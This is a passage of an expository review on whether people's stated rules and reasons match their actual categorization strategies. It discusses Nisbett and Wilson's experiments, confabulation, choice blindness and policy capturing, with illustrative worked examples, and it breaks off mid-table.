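# The reliability of people's verbal reports about the rules they classify by

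## Stated rules, the strategies people use, and how the two are compared

People who learn to sort things into categories can usually say how they do it. A doctor can explain why one patient gets a drug and another does not, and a volunteer who has sorted drawings into two groups in a laboratory can offer a rule for telling them apart. Psychologists have long doubted that such explanations match what people do. This doubt also matters outside the laboratory, because a lot of social science consists of asking people why they did things, such as taking a job or leaving a marriage.

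The social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the best-known statement of doubt about people's reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that they explain themselves using general beliefs about what causes what. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed some two decades of later research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences drive decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how they had chosen between homes to rent or films to watch, and many of the answers were accurate. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks, and a good deal comes from what each group of researchers compared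 the answers with.

### What a report can be wrong about

The *correct rule* defines the category and is set by an experimenter or a computer model. The *response strategy* is how a person actually assigns items to categories, which researchers have to infer from the person's responses. The *stated rule* is the rule the person says they used. *Self-insight* is how closely the stated rule matches the response strategy, regardless of whether either is correct.

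An example with invented numbers makes the difference visible. It simplifies a task that Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, gave to volunteers, who sorted lines of varying length and orientation and afterwards described their strategy in words or pictures. Suppose that each line has a length L and a steepness S, both running from 0 to 100. A line belongs to category A if L exceeds S, and to category B otherwise. After some practice a learner says, "It's an A if the length is over 50." For four lines, the correct rule and the learner's rule give these answers:

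| Length L | Steepness S | Correct rule (A if L exceeds S) | Stated rule (A if L is over 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | A | A |
| 40 | 20 | A | B |
| 60 | 80 | B | A |
| 30 | 60 | B | B |

If the learner answered A, A, B, B, every answer is correct, but following the stated rule would have given different answers for the second and third lines. The learner has misdescribed both the category and their own behaviour, and can classify the lines more accurately than they can describe the rule.

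If the learner answered A, B, A, B, half the answers are wrong, but the stated rule predicts all four. The learner has therefore described their own behaviour accurately, even though they are wrong about the category.

A person can also state the correct rule for a category without having used it to classify. For example, someone might label a series of items A or B and then say, "It's an A if it's longer than it is steep." They may have classified the items by length alone, then worked out the rule near the end or heard it from a friend.

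A researcher who checks "length over 50" only against the correct rule will mark the first two learners equally wrong, although one of them accurately described what they did. The researcher can't rely on a learner's score to tell whether they used the correct strategy either. In the categories that Edmunds and colleagues used, a person who attended to only one of the two features could still classify about 75% of the lines correctly.

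### Why every study needs a benchmark

Researchers have to infer a response strategy from a list of answers, and many strategies can produce the same list. For instance, the four correct answers above also follow from the rule "A if the steepness is under 50", which ignores length. A fifth line with a length of 80 and a steepness of 60 could separate the two rules, because the correct rule gives A and the steepness rule gives B. But other rules will give the same answers as the correct rule on all five lines, and learners also make mistakes and change their approach halfway through.

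Researchers have no perfectly valid and detailed record of the mental process to check a report against, as Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) observed in *The validity of verbal protocols*, a study of what happens when people think aloud while solving problems. Designing a category to favour one strategy does not solve the problem, because learners may not use that strategy (*Asking the right questions*, 2025). Every study therefore needs a benchmark to stand in for the strategy, and studies in this field use one or more of three benchmarks.

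One way to check people's explanations is to plant a cause, by changing something in the situation and seeing whether their choices change with it. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, among them "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide." The comparison shows that the pairs influenced some of the students, but not which ones. On these figures, roughly half of those who gave a prompted answer would have given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may be the true explanation.

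Another benchmark is a model that the researcher fits to a long run of one person's answers. In policy capturing, the model estimates how much weight a judge gives each piece of information. A decision-bound model estimates the boundary between the items a person calls A and those they call B. Researchers can use these models to assess the accuracy of an individual's report, which they usually can't do with a planted cause. However, the result depends on which models the researcher tried. Morris and colleagues note that much of the early work on choices like those in their study assumed that everyone weighs all the features of each option and adds the results. In their own data, that description fitted only 40% of participants, and the rest used various shortcuts. In the older studies, someone who used a shortcut and honestly reported it would have seemed not to know how they made their choices.

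The last benchmark is a second person's performance. A *matched observer* sees the same information or the same choices as the first person and guesses that person's reasons. If observers do as well as the people who made the choices, those people may also have been inferring their reasons from their behavior instead of being directly aware of them. Morris and colleagues showed observers every choice that someone else had made and paid them for guessing accurately how that person had made it. In their studies, the observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. A second person can also try to classify new items using the first person's stated rule, which tests how much usable information the rule contains.

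Whichever benchmark a researcher uses, a mismatch between it and the stated rule can come from a flaw in how either was obtained. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, makes this point about studies of expert judgment. In these studies, the researcher infers the judge's policy statistically from the judgments and also asks the judge about it. A poor statistical model or a poor question can create a mismatch even when the judge has excellent self-insight. Sher and Winkielman (2014) make a similar point about research on unconscious influence in general, which compares what affects behaviour with what people report. They argue that such research is only as convincing as its method of eliciting the reports.

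### Omission, distortion and confabulation

Even when the benchmark is sound, a report can fail to match it in different ways. If a learner's answers depend equally on length and steepness, but the learner says "I went by length", the report has an *omission*. Omissions are common when people would not think of the influence. For example, familiarity makes people like things more, but *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) notes that people typically do not report this influence.

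If the learner says "mostly length, with steepness to settle the close ones", the report is a *distortion*, because it names the right features but gets their roles wrong. Newell and Shanks describe a distortion that recurs in studies of experts, who tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones.

People can also report thoughts they never had. Russo and colleagues call this an error of commission, and they regard it as usually more serious for a researcher than an error of omission, in which a missing thought leaves a gap in the data. The researcher analyzes an invented thought as though it were genuine.

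*Confabulation* overlaps with all of these, because the word refers to where an explanation comes from. A person confabulates when they sincerely explain their own behaviour without knowing its cause. The philosopher Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in the evidence rather than by its falsity, because someone with no access to the real cause may still name it by accident.

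She illustrates the difference with imaginary shoppers in a real experiment. Nisbett and Wilson had asked passersby to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, and people strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right without mentioning its position. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each choose that pair and each say they did so because it was the brightest:

- Sylvia had come to believe that the pair was the brightest, and chose it for that reason. Her belief about the stockings is false and her account of her choice is true. She is in the same position as the learner who answered A, B, A, B and said so.
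- Roberto chose the pair because of where it lay. He does not know this, and brightness strikes him as a sensible reason. He confabulates, and he picks up a false belief about the stockings in the process.
- Swati also chose by position, but she took "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice. She was never trying to report a cause.

Roberto, Sylvia and Swati all use the same words. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most plausible reading of what happened in the experiment, but allows that some participants may have been like Sylvia or Swati.

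A researcher can therefore detect omissions and distortions by comparing the report with the benchmark, but not confabulation, because a confabulated report can still be accurate. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people's explanations are right whenever the real cause is one that anyone would expect. Someone who says they rented the bigger flat because it was bigger may be reporting their actual thinking or making the same guess a stranger would make. Matched observers are so important to the argument because their answers provide an estimate of how accurate guesses alone would be.

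### Four criteria for a fair test

Newell and Shanks set out four conditions that a question about awareness should meet before anyone concludes from the answer that a person did not know what they were doing. The simple examples below show how a test can fail each one.

| Criterion | What it requires | A test that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that do not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the report | A manager who favours tall applicants has to give reasons in front of a colleague, and keeps quiet about height |
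| Relevance | The question should concern only information that bears on the behaviour | A researcher asks someone who sorted lines by length for the rule that compares length with steepness |
| Immediacy | The report should come during the task, if asking does not alter the behaviour, or as soon afterwards as possible | Learners practise with feedback, sort 40 more items without it, and only then say what they relied on |
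| Sensitivity | The person should have the best conditions for remembering, such as the cues that prompted the behaviour | A researcher asks about the lines with none of them on the screen |

Relevance is the biggest problem in research on categories. In a typical study, the experimenter builds a rule into the materials, and people learn to respond well but cannot state the rule afterwards. Newell and Shanks argue that this does not show that people follow the rule unconsciously, because they may not be following it at all. Many people in such experiments compare new items with whole items they remember, or rely on small partial rules that usually work. Their failure to report the experimenter's rule then does not show whether they know their own strategy. In the terms used above, an experimenter who concludes that they follow the rule unconsciously has compared the stated rule with the correct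 rule, but drawn a conclusion about the response strategy.

The criterion also excludes causes that are too far back. A diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she believes that because her mother told her so years ago. If she mentions her belief but not her mother when explaining the order, she has still given the reason she acted on.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a question is relevant. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025), people who had sorted shapes into "blickets" and "daxes" had to write down the rule they had developed or, if they had found no perfect rule, their best one. That wording encourages people to give a rule that fits the category, whether or not they ever sorted by it. In their second experiment, Edmunds and colleagues instead asked for instructions that would let another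 participant "exactly copy your pattern of responding", which is directly about behaviour. The same ambiguity affects questions about how "important" a piece of information was. Newell and Shanks suspect that some judges answer with how well it predicts the outcome, when the researcher wanted to know how much they had used it.

Asking people to put their strategy into words immediately may lead them to use a different one afterward, a risk noted in the criterion itself. To avoid this, the researchers who used the blickets and daxes waited until all the sorting tasks were over to ask their questions, and accepted that people might forget something in the meantime. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (2025) describes the same trade-off for tests of whether people saw a stimulus: asking at the end leaves the task undisturbed but misses changes in awareness from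 one trial to the next.

Statisticians use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean that a measure gives consistent results when repeated or split in half. Tests of awareness often do badly by that standard too. According to *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* (2024), one group of researchers calculated the consistency of the awareness measures in 18 experiments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It exceeded 0.7 in only four experiments and was negative or close to zero in nine. A measure that inconsistent cannot distinguish people who knew something from people who did not.

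The four criteria mainly protect against declaring people unaware when the researcher merely asked badly. They protect less against crediting people with awareness they lack. When Nisbett and Wilson's students were asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. By the standard of sensitivity, a direct question is better than an open "why" because it helps people remember, but it can also suggest an influence to them. For one of the prompted words, the number of students who claimed an influence was nearly two and a half times the number whom the pairs had plausibly influenced.

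Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when a study fails the criteria. Strictly, such a study leaves the question open. Some commentators on the 2014 review wanted to assume that all decision making is unconscious unless researchers prove otherwise. In their reply, Shanks and Newell rejected both the assumption and the burden of proof that came with it. For research on stated rules, it seems safer to make no default assumption either way, and to check which benchmark each study used and whether its question gave people a fair chance to report what they knew.

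### When the correct rule belongs to a machine

Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models arrive at their outputs, sometimes ask people to say what a model has learned and take a good answer as a sign of understanding. Here too, the rule people state can differ from the strategy they use. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, a type of test known as forward simulation. Coloured highlighting was meant to show which part of each curve had determined the classification. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 people whose highlighting was fully accurate, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Twelve of those 23 stated the right rule, nine stated a wrong one and two gave none. Baer and colleagues suggest that the other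 eleven may have learned to use the highlighting without grasping the AI's rule, or may have grasped the rule but been unable to put it into words. They note that answers to a single open-ended question are not enough to determine which.

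## Experiments that conceal the cause of a choice and ask for the reason

When people fail to mention a cause that a researcher has planted, their explanations are at least incomplete. Showing that they made up the reasons they do give requires further evidence.

### Stockings, word pairs and other planted causes

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known example, the identical stockings, by accident. In what looked like a consumer survey in shops, they were trying to influence people's opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. That failed, but the position of the clothes affected the judgments of both the 52 passersby who were shown the stockings and the 378 who were shown four different nightgowns. People preferred the rightmost pair of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied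 it, usually with a worried look.

In the experiment with word pairs and the detergent, all eight pairs made the intended answers more common. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, so they had not simply forgotten them, but they did not connect the pairs with their answers.

People also made the opposite mistake and said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene about equally moving with or without it, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. In a similar study, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their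 ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of his accent and looks, and thought instead that his accent and looks had made them dislike him.

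Nisbett and Wilson took such mistakes as evidence that people explain themselves using shared theories of what causes what. For example, someone might say they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. On this account, they asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that their worst enemies were not there. The check draws on private knowledge, because only they know who their enemies are, but they did not observe the company causing their enjoyment.

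The experiments support this conclusion less firmly than they support the claim that people overlook influences. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which details would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They acknowledged that a planted detail may have been only one of several things needed to produce a response, so a participant who named something else may have named the more important cause. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also did not show that people can never report such influences. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if someone coached them to attend to their own thinking and then interrupted them mid-decision.

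### Judges and observers of a job applicant

In an experiment published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea of shared theories by comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Their study is the closest of the early ones to classification because participants had to combine several known features of a case into a judgment, much as a learner combines the length and steepness of a line.

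The participants, all women, read a long file on a woman who had applied to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts independently. Four of them appeared in some files and were left out of others: that the applicant was physically attractive, that she had superb academic qualifications, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

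Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients' problems, how intelligent the applicant was and how flexible she would be. The reader then said how the facts had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, used the same seven-point scale to answer questions such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

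Because only some readers saw each fact, Nisbett and Bellows could calculate its actual effect by subtracting the average rating of readers who had not seen it from the average rating of those who had. They then compared these effects with the readers' average reports and the observers' average guesses. Nisbett and Wilson gave the results as correlations, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

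| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' guesses matched the actual effects just as well, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, since people broadly agree on what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports and the observers' guesses were both almost unrelated to the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

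The proposal is good, and later researchers have used it to reach more favourable conclusions about self-knowledge. But the correlations call for caution, because each compares averages for only five facts, and one odd fact could change it a great deal. The averages also don't show whether a reader who said the spilled coffee put her off was actually put off by it.

### What a reader or a shopper could have known

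Smith and Miller (1978) obtained the data on the job applicant and looked for this kind of individual self-knowledge. MacCoun's master's thesis on the dispute, *In Search of Introspection* (1983), reports their finding that readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to have above-average ratings for that fact. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence that people have some access to their own mental processes.

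The reanalysis does not fully support that conclusion. A reader who noticed that she had rated the applicant unusually highly could have inferred from her rating, as an onlooker could, that the applicant's good points must have impressed her. Still, the reanalysis shows that averaging had hidden a real connection between what individual readers said and how they judged.

Smith and Miller objected more generally that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not be proved wrong. Under the theory, an inaccurate report means that the person had no access to the cause, and an accurate one means that the person made a lucky guess. This criticism is fair for the experiments with stockings and word pairs. It is weaker for the experiment with the job applicant, in which the observers provided an independent measure of how accurate guesses could be. If the readers had done much better than the observers,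 that would have been evidence against the theory.

Several critics, including K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in a 1980 paper on verbal reports, also thought the design made the task too hard for participants. A reader who sees a single file, in which the applicant spills coffee, has no version without the spill to compare it with. Even the experimenters could find the effect only by comparing two groups of readers. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people face the same problem in ordinary life, since nobody meets two identical people of whom only one has spilled coffee. They also argued that people who did see both versions might detect the influence by watching how their own ratings changed, without introspection. MacCoun thought their standard for comparing two versions of a case was too strict, because hardly any experiment could hold everything else constant. Researchers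 later gave each judge many cases, and Newell and Shanks cite three such challenges from the 1980s in which people explained their own responses better than observers did.

Ericsson and Simon's main contribution was a theory of which thoughts people can report. By MacCoun's account, they held that people can say aloud what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Once new information displaces it, people can report it only if they stored it in long-term memory and can retrieve it. If a thought did not come in words, they must first translate it into words. On this theory, a shopper may have had a reportable thought about the stockings and forgotten it before the interviewer asked.

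MacCoun expected people to report more accurately what had influenced their judgments if they thought aloud or paid close attention while judging. He had three groups evaluate 32 imaginary people from descriptions of their traits. One group thought aloud, another was told to attend carefully, and the third had no special instructions. Their later reports about what had influenced them were more accurate than chance, but the groups did not differ significantly.

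Newell and Shanks question whether shoppers in the stocking experiment could have reported position as a cause of their choice. Following Smith and Miller, they argue that position was probably not the immediate cause of anyone's choice. Suppose that a shopper looks at four equally good pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is at least as good as the one before. She will end up with the pair on the right. She has judged by quality throughout, and position has only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a decision nobody would say Thursday had unconsciously influenced.

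This explanation is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something like it when they wondered whether shoppers had a habit of holding out for later items. Their 1978 follow-up paper confirmed that people had generally examined the stockings from left to right. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so the experiment cannot show whether they were aware of doing it. One might expect a shopper who knew she had used this rule to say that the last pair was no worse than the others, but the shoppers claimed that it was better.

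A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks' review raised this last difficulty. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. The philosopher compared the experiment to testing colour vision in dim light, and suggested that people might introspect well when they have a reason for a choice and guess when they have none. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues instead that sceptical readings of the experiment treat the causes of a decision process as the thing people introspect, when the proper target is the process itself.

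Both points limit what we can conclude from the stocking experiment. They matter less for the job applicant experiment, because the applicant's file gave readers plenty of real reasons to like or dislike her.

### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In healthy people, researchers can only infer that someone had no access to the cause of an action. Firmer evidence comes from some patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If such a patient looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, and a picture flashed on the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech in most people.

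In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement with a patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures among several in front of him. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a snow shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

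Half of this answer was correct, since he had chosen the chicken because of the claw. The other half was a confabulation. He had chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the side of his brain that produced the explanation had received no information about the snow. He could see his hand pointing to the shovel, and he gave a sensible reason for the choice without saying that he was guessing.

The case shows that a person can explain an action fluently and confidently without knowing its cause. Sounding confident is therefore poor evidence that someone knows why they acted. The case cannot show how often this happens in people with intact brains, because the operation caused the patient's ignorance. In most people the two halves of the brain constantly exchange information, so a researcher who suspects that someone doesn't know the cause of an action has to show it by other means. Rieznik,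 Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, describe the wider doubts about whether people know their own reasons as an extrapolation from split-brain patients.

### Choice blindness

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed healthy participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps at once. Otherwise they usually accepted the photograph and explained why they had chosen it. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

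Nisbett and Wilson judged the accuracy of introspection by comparison with a control group, as Johansson and colleagues (2006) discuss in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*. Swapping the photographs addresses this weakness of the earlier experiments by letting researchers check each individual answer. If a participant cites earrings but the woman they actually chose wore none, earrings were not the reason. The check is weaker for vaguer answers such as a nice smile, because both women might have one and it might really have been what the participant liked.

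Johansson and his colleagues also found no significant differences in content between explanations of swapped photographs and explanations of genuine choices. They suggested that people might be confabulating in both cases. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that people tend to describe the photograph in front of them, whether or not they remember what made them choose.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also obtained the effect in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, using a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their explanations. The researchers swapped five of each person's choices for the rejected face. Participants objected at once to 27 of the 160 swaps (17%), close to the original figure. No one objected to a face they had actually chosen.

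Rieznik and colleagues studied political opinions a week before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians posing as researchers asked 56 people in Buenos Aires how far they agreed with 12 statements, secretly reversed some of the answers, and then asked people to justify them. People noticed something wrong with 53 of the 131 reversed answers that they had to justify, or 40%. They attributed the discrepancy to their own mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. Counts based on complaints could therefore miss some of the reversals that people notice, because people who think they have made a mistake may correct it quietly or let it pass.

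There were signs in both studies that people sometimes noticed a swap without reporting it. Of the 12 people in Singapore who objected to at least one swap, seven failed to report later ones, even though they already knew that swaps could happen. When Taya and colleagues asked afterwards whether participants had noticed any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to 24 of the 32. The researchers warned that some of these late reports could be guesses.

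Rieznik and colleagues also ran an online version, in which participants did not ask to change 55% of 4,848 reversed answers. Participants expressed less confidence in these answers than in those that had not been reversed. The researchers concluded that people had detected the change unconsciously. But they might equally have sensed that something was wrong and decided that it wasn't worth correcting, especially as the altered answers were always close to the middle of the scale.

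### People who notice a swap and say nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how many people notice a swap without mentioning it. In the first, 41 people chose the colour photograph they thought had scored higher for beauty in a competition. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white.

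Each participant chose between two pictures 30 times on a computer, which swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one on eight of those choices. After a swap, the rejected picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice aloud. Meanwhile, a camera recorded the participant's pupil size, which increases when people are surprised or aroused. Nobody had told the participants about the swaps or encouraged them to report anything odd. At the end, Grassi and colleagues asked whether they had noticed anything special, explained the swaps, and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

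| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that participants reported at once | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Reported swaps that they picked out afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs that they picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

(The counts of unreported swaps leave out a few ambiguous answers.)

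In the first experiment, ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. They later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures on the screen. People who reported some swaps but not others usually explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant responded to the first two swaps by exclaiming "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained why they had chosen the picture.

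The pupil recordings were consistent with this. In both experiments, people's pupils grew larger after swapped pictures than after genuine choices, whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues could use pupil size alone to tell swapped from unswapped pictures somewhat better than chance, with 65.5% correct for the photographs and 60.8% for the faces. They could not use it to tell whether a person had reported a swap.

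Larger pupils do not prove that someone consciously noticed the swap. An earlier study also found them after unreported swaps, and its authors took them as a sign of mental effort in people unaware of any change. The memory test is better evidence, but it also has a flaw. Someone who sees both pictures again and remembers explaining the one they like less could infer that a swap happened without having noticed it at the time. Grassi and colleagues mention this kind of inference among their study's limitations.

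The answers people gave before anyone told them about the swaps are the hardest to explain away. When Grassi and colleagues asked the 41 people in the first experiment whether anything had seemed special, 30 described the changed selections. In the second experiment, only 11 of the 20 who answered did so.

Some of the comparisons rest on little data. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable pupil recordings for swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later, with 16 recordings in total. Their pupils were slightly larger than after genuine choices, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a real difference could easily go undetected with so few recordings. The same problem affects the finding that pupils reacted equally to reported and unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues estimated that comparisons with fewer than 16 people had less than a 60% chance of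 detecting a moderate difference.

Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. The estimate was 83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces, which the original experiment used. The figure for faces is probably too low, because participants later picked out only 53% of the face swaps they had reported. If they were equally bad at picking out swaps they had noticed but not reported, they had noticed roughly half of the unreported face swaps, after allowing for mistaken picks.

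This considerably weakens the argument for confabulation. Someone who knows that the picture is the wrong one, assumes that the experimenter wants them to carry on, and thinks of something nice to say about it is cooperating with a strange request, not sincerely explaining a choice. The 87% of swaps that passed without comment in 2005 therefore cannot all be counted as confabulation. People facing an experimenter across a table may have been even more reluctant to speak up, since a complaint would have amounted to an accusation. Others may have changed their minds when they saw the second face again and honestly explained their new opinion. Taya and colleagues found that swaps shifted people's ratings towards the rejected faces later in the same session, although the effect had disappeared about two weeks later.

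But Grassi and colleagues go too far when they suggest that failures of detection may play no part. In the second experiment, participants neither reported nor later recognised 48 of the 184 face swaps, about a quarter of the total. They may have noticed some of those and forgotten them. For the others, confabulation remains a reasonable explanation. People also suspect a computer error more easily than a conjuring trick with a photograph, so the proportion who were really fooled may have been higher in 2005. People's silence in these experiments is a bad measure of what they know. It also depends on how the researcher asks, since people detect many more swaps when an interviewer first guides them back through the moment of choice.

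### Single choices and learned rules

In all these experiments, the researchers asked about a preference, an impression or a word that came to mind. The shoppers chose once, and Nisbett and Bellows's participants each judged one applicant. Participants in the face experiments made many choices, but they had no rule to learn and no feedback on which face was correct. A person who prefers one face to another may not have followed any rule that could be put into words, whereas someone who has sorted several hundred lines into two categories has at least had the chance to form, test and revise one.

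Nisbett and Wilson discussed one line of research that comes closer to learning a rule. Participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "good" or "uh huh" after words of a certain kind, such as plural nouns. Participants began to produce more of those words. The first researchers to try this reported that participants were unaware of the connection. Later researchers questioned people more thoroughly and found that everyone who had learned to produce the words could also describe the connection. Some psychologists suspected that the questions had revealed it. Nisbett and Wilson thought accurate reports were unsurprising here, since the experimenter's approval was almost the only thing happening in the room and was an obvious reason to keep producing plurals.

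Nisbett and Wilson expected some experts to describe their judgments correctly, because these experts can recite what they were taught. University admissions officers and car mechanics, for example, have learned explicitly what should influence their decisions, and they get feedback on whether they are following the rules.

Learners of an artificial category also get feedback, but no one has taught them the rule, and no common belief links a long, shallow line to the letter A. Their reports could still be wrong, or could describe a rule they worked out only when asked. But if a learner accurately describes an unusual strategy of their own, it is much harder to argue that they only gave the answer anyone would give.

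## Stated weights compared with weights inferred from judgments

Researchers can't infer how a person weighs job applicants' qualities from her judgment of a single applicant. In policy capturing, they therefore give each judge many cases, whereas Nisbett and Bellows gave each reader only one.

### How policy capturing works

The researcher describes every case by the same few facts, or *cues*, and varies them as independently as possible. If all the diabetic patients in a study also had high cholesterol, the researcher could not tell from the ratings which condition a doctor had responded to. The judge rates each case, and the researcher fits a regression to that judge's ratings alone. The regression is an equation that multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, with the weights chosen to match the ratings as closely as possible. The judge then says how much each cue counted,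 and the researcher compares these stated weights with the fitted ones, usually by correlating them.

Suppose a doctor reads descriptions of eight patients and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely she would be to prescribe each one a cholesterol-lowering drug. The numbers here are invented.

| Cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history of heart disease | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | 90 |
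| High | Yes | No | 80 |
| High | No | Yes | 65 |
| High | No | No | 65 |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | 45 |
| Moderate | Yes | No | 45 |
| Moderate | No | Yes | 20 |
| Moderate | No | No | 30 |

Every combination of facts occurs once, so each cue's weight is the average rating of the patients who had it minus the average rating of those who did not. For high cholesterol that is 75 minus 35, or 40 points. For diabetes it is 65 minus 45, or 20 points. Patients with and without a family history both average 55, so the weight for family history is 0. If the researcher starts from 25 for a patient with neither high cholesterol nor diabetes and adds the weight of each cue a patient has, each result is within five points of that patient's rating.

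The researcher now asks the doctor to rate how much each fact counted, from 0 to 10. The doctor answers 9 for cholesterol, 6 for diabetes and 6 for family history.

| | Cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of the fitted total | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Stated weight | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of the stated total (rounded) | 43% | 29% | 29% |

The correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of weights makes the doctor's self-insight look better than it is. The doctor gave more than a quarter of the weight to a fact that made no difference on average, and too little to the one that mattered most. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, give a more extreme case, in which one judge puts practically all the weight on one of two cues and another divides it almost equally. Their weights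 correlate perfectly because both judges favor the same cue. A correlation can also be misleadingly low when a judge treats all the cues about equally, because small errors in the estimates are then enough to change their order.

### What doctors said and what they prescribed

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering* reports a 1993 study in which Evans, Harries and colleagues applied the method to 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read descriptions of 130 imaginary patients on a computer and marked on a line how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The descriptions contained 13 cues, from cholesterol level and blood pressure to the patient's occupation and personality. Afterwards an interviewer went through the cues one at a time. The doctors said whether each cue had made them more likely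 to prescribe, less likely, or neither, and rated from 0 to 10 how much it had affected their decisions.

The researchers obtained usable ratings from 33 doctors and interviews from 34. For seven of the cues, the table gives the number of doctors who said the cue made them more likely to prescribe, and the number whose ratings showed a statistically significant effect in that direction.

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed this (of 33) |
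|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
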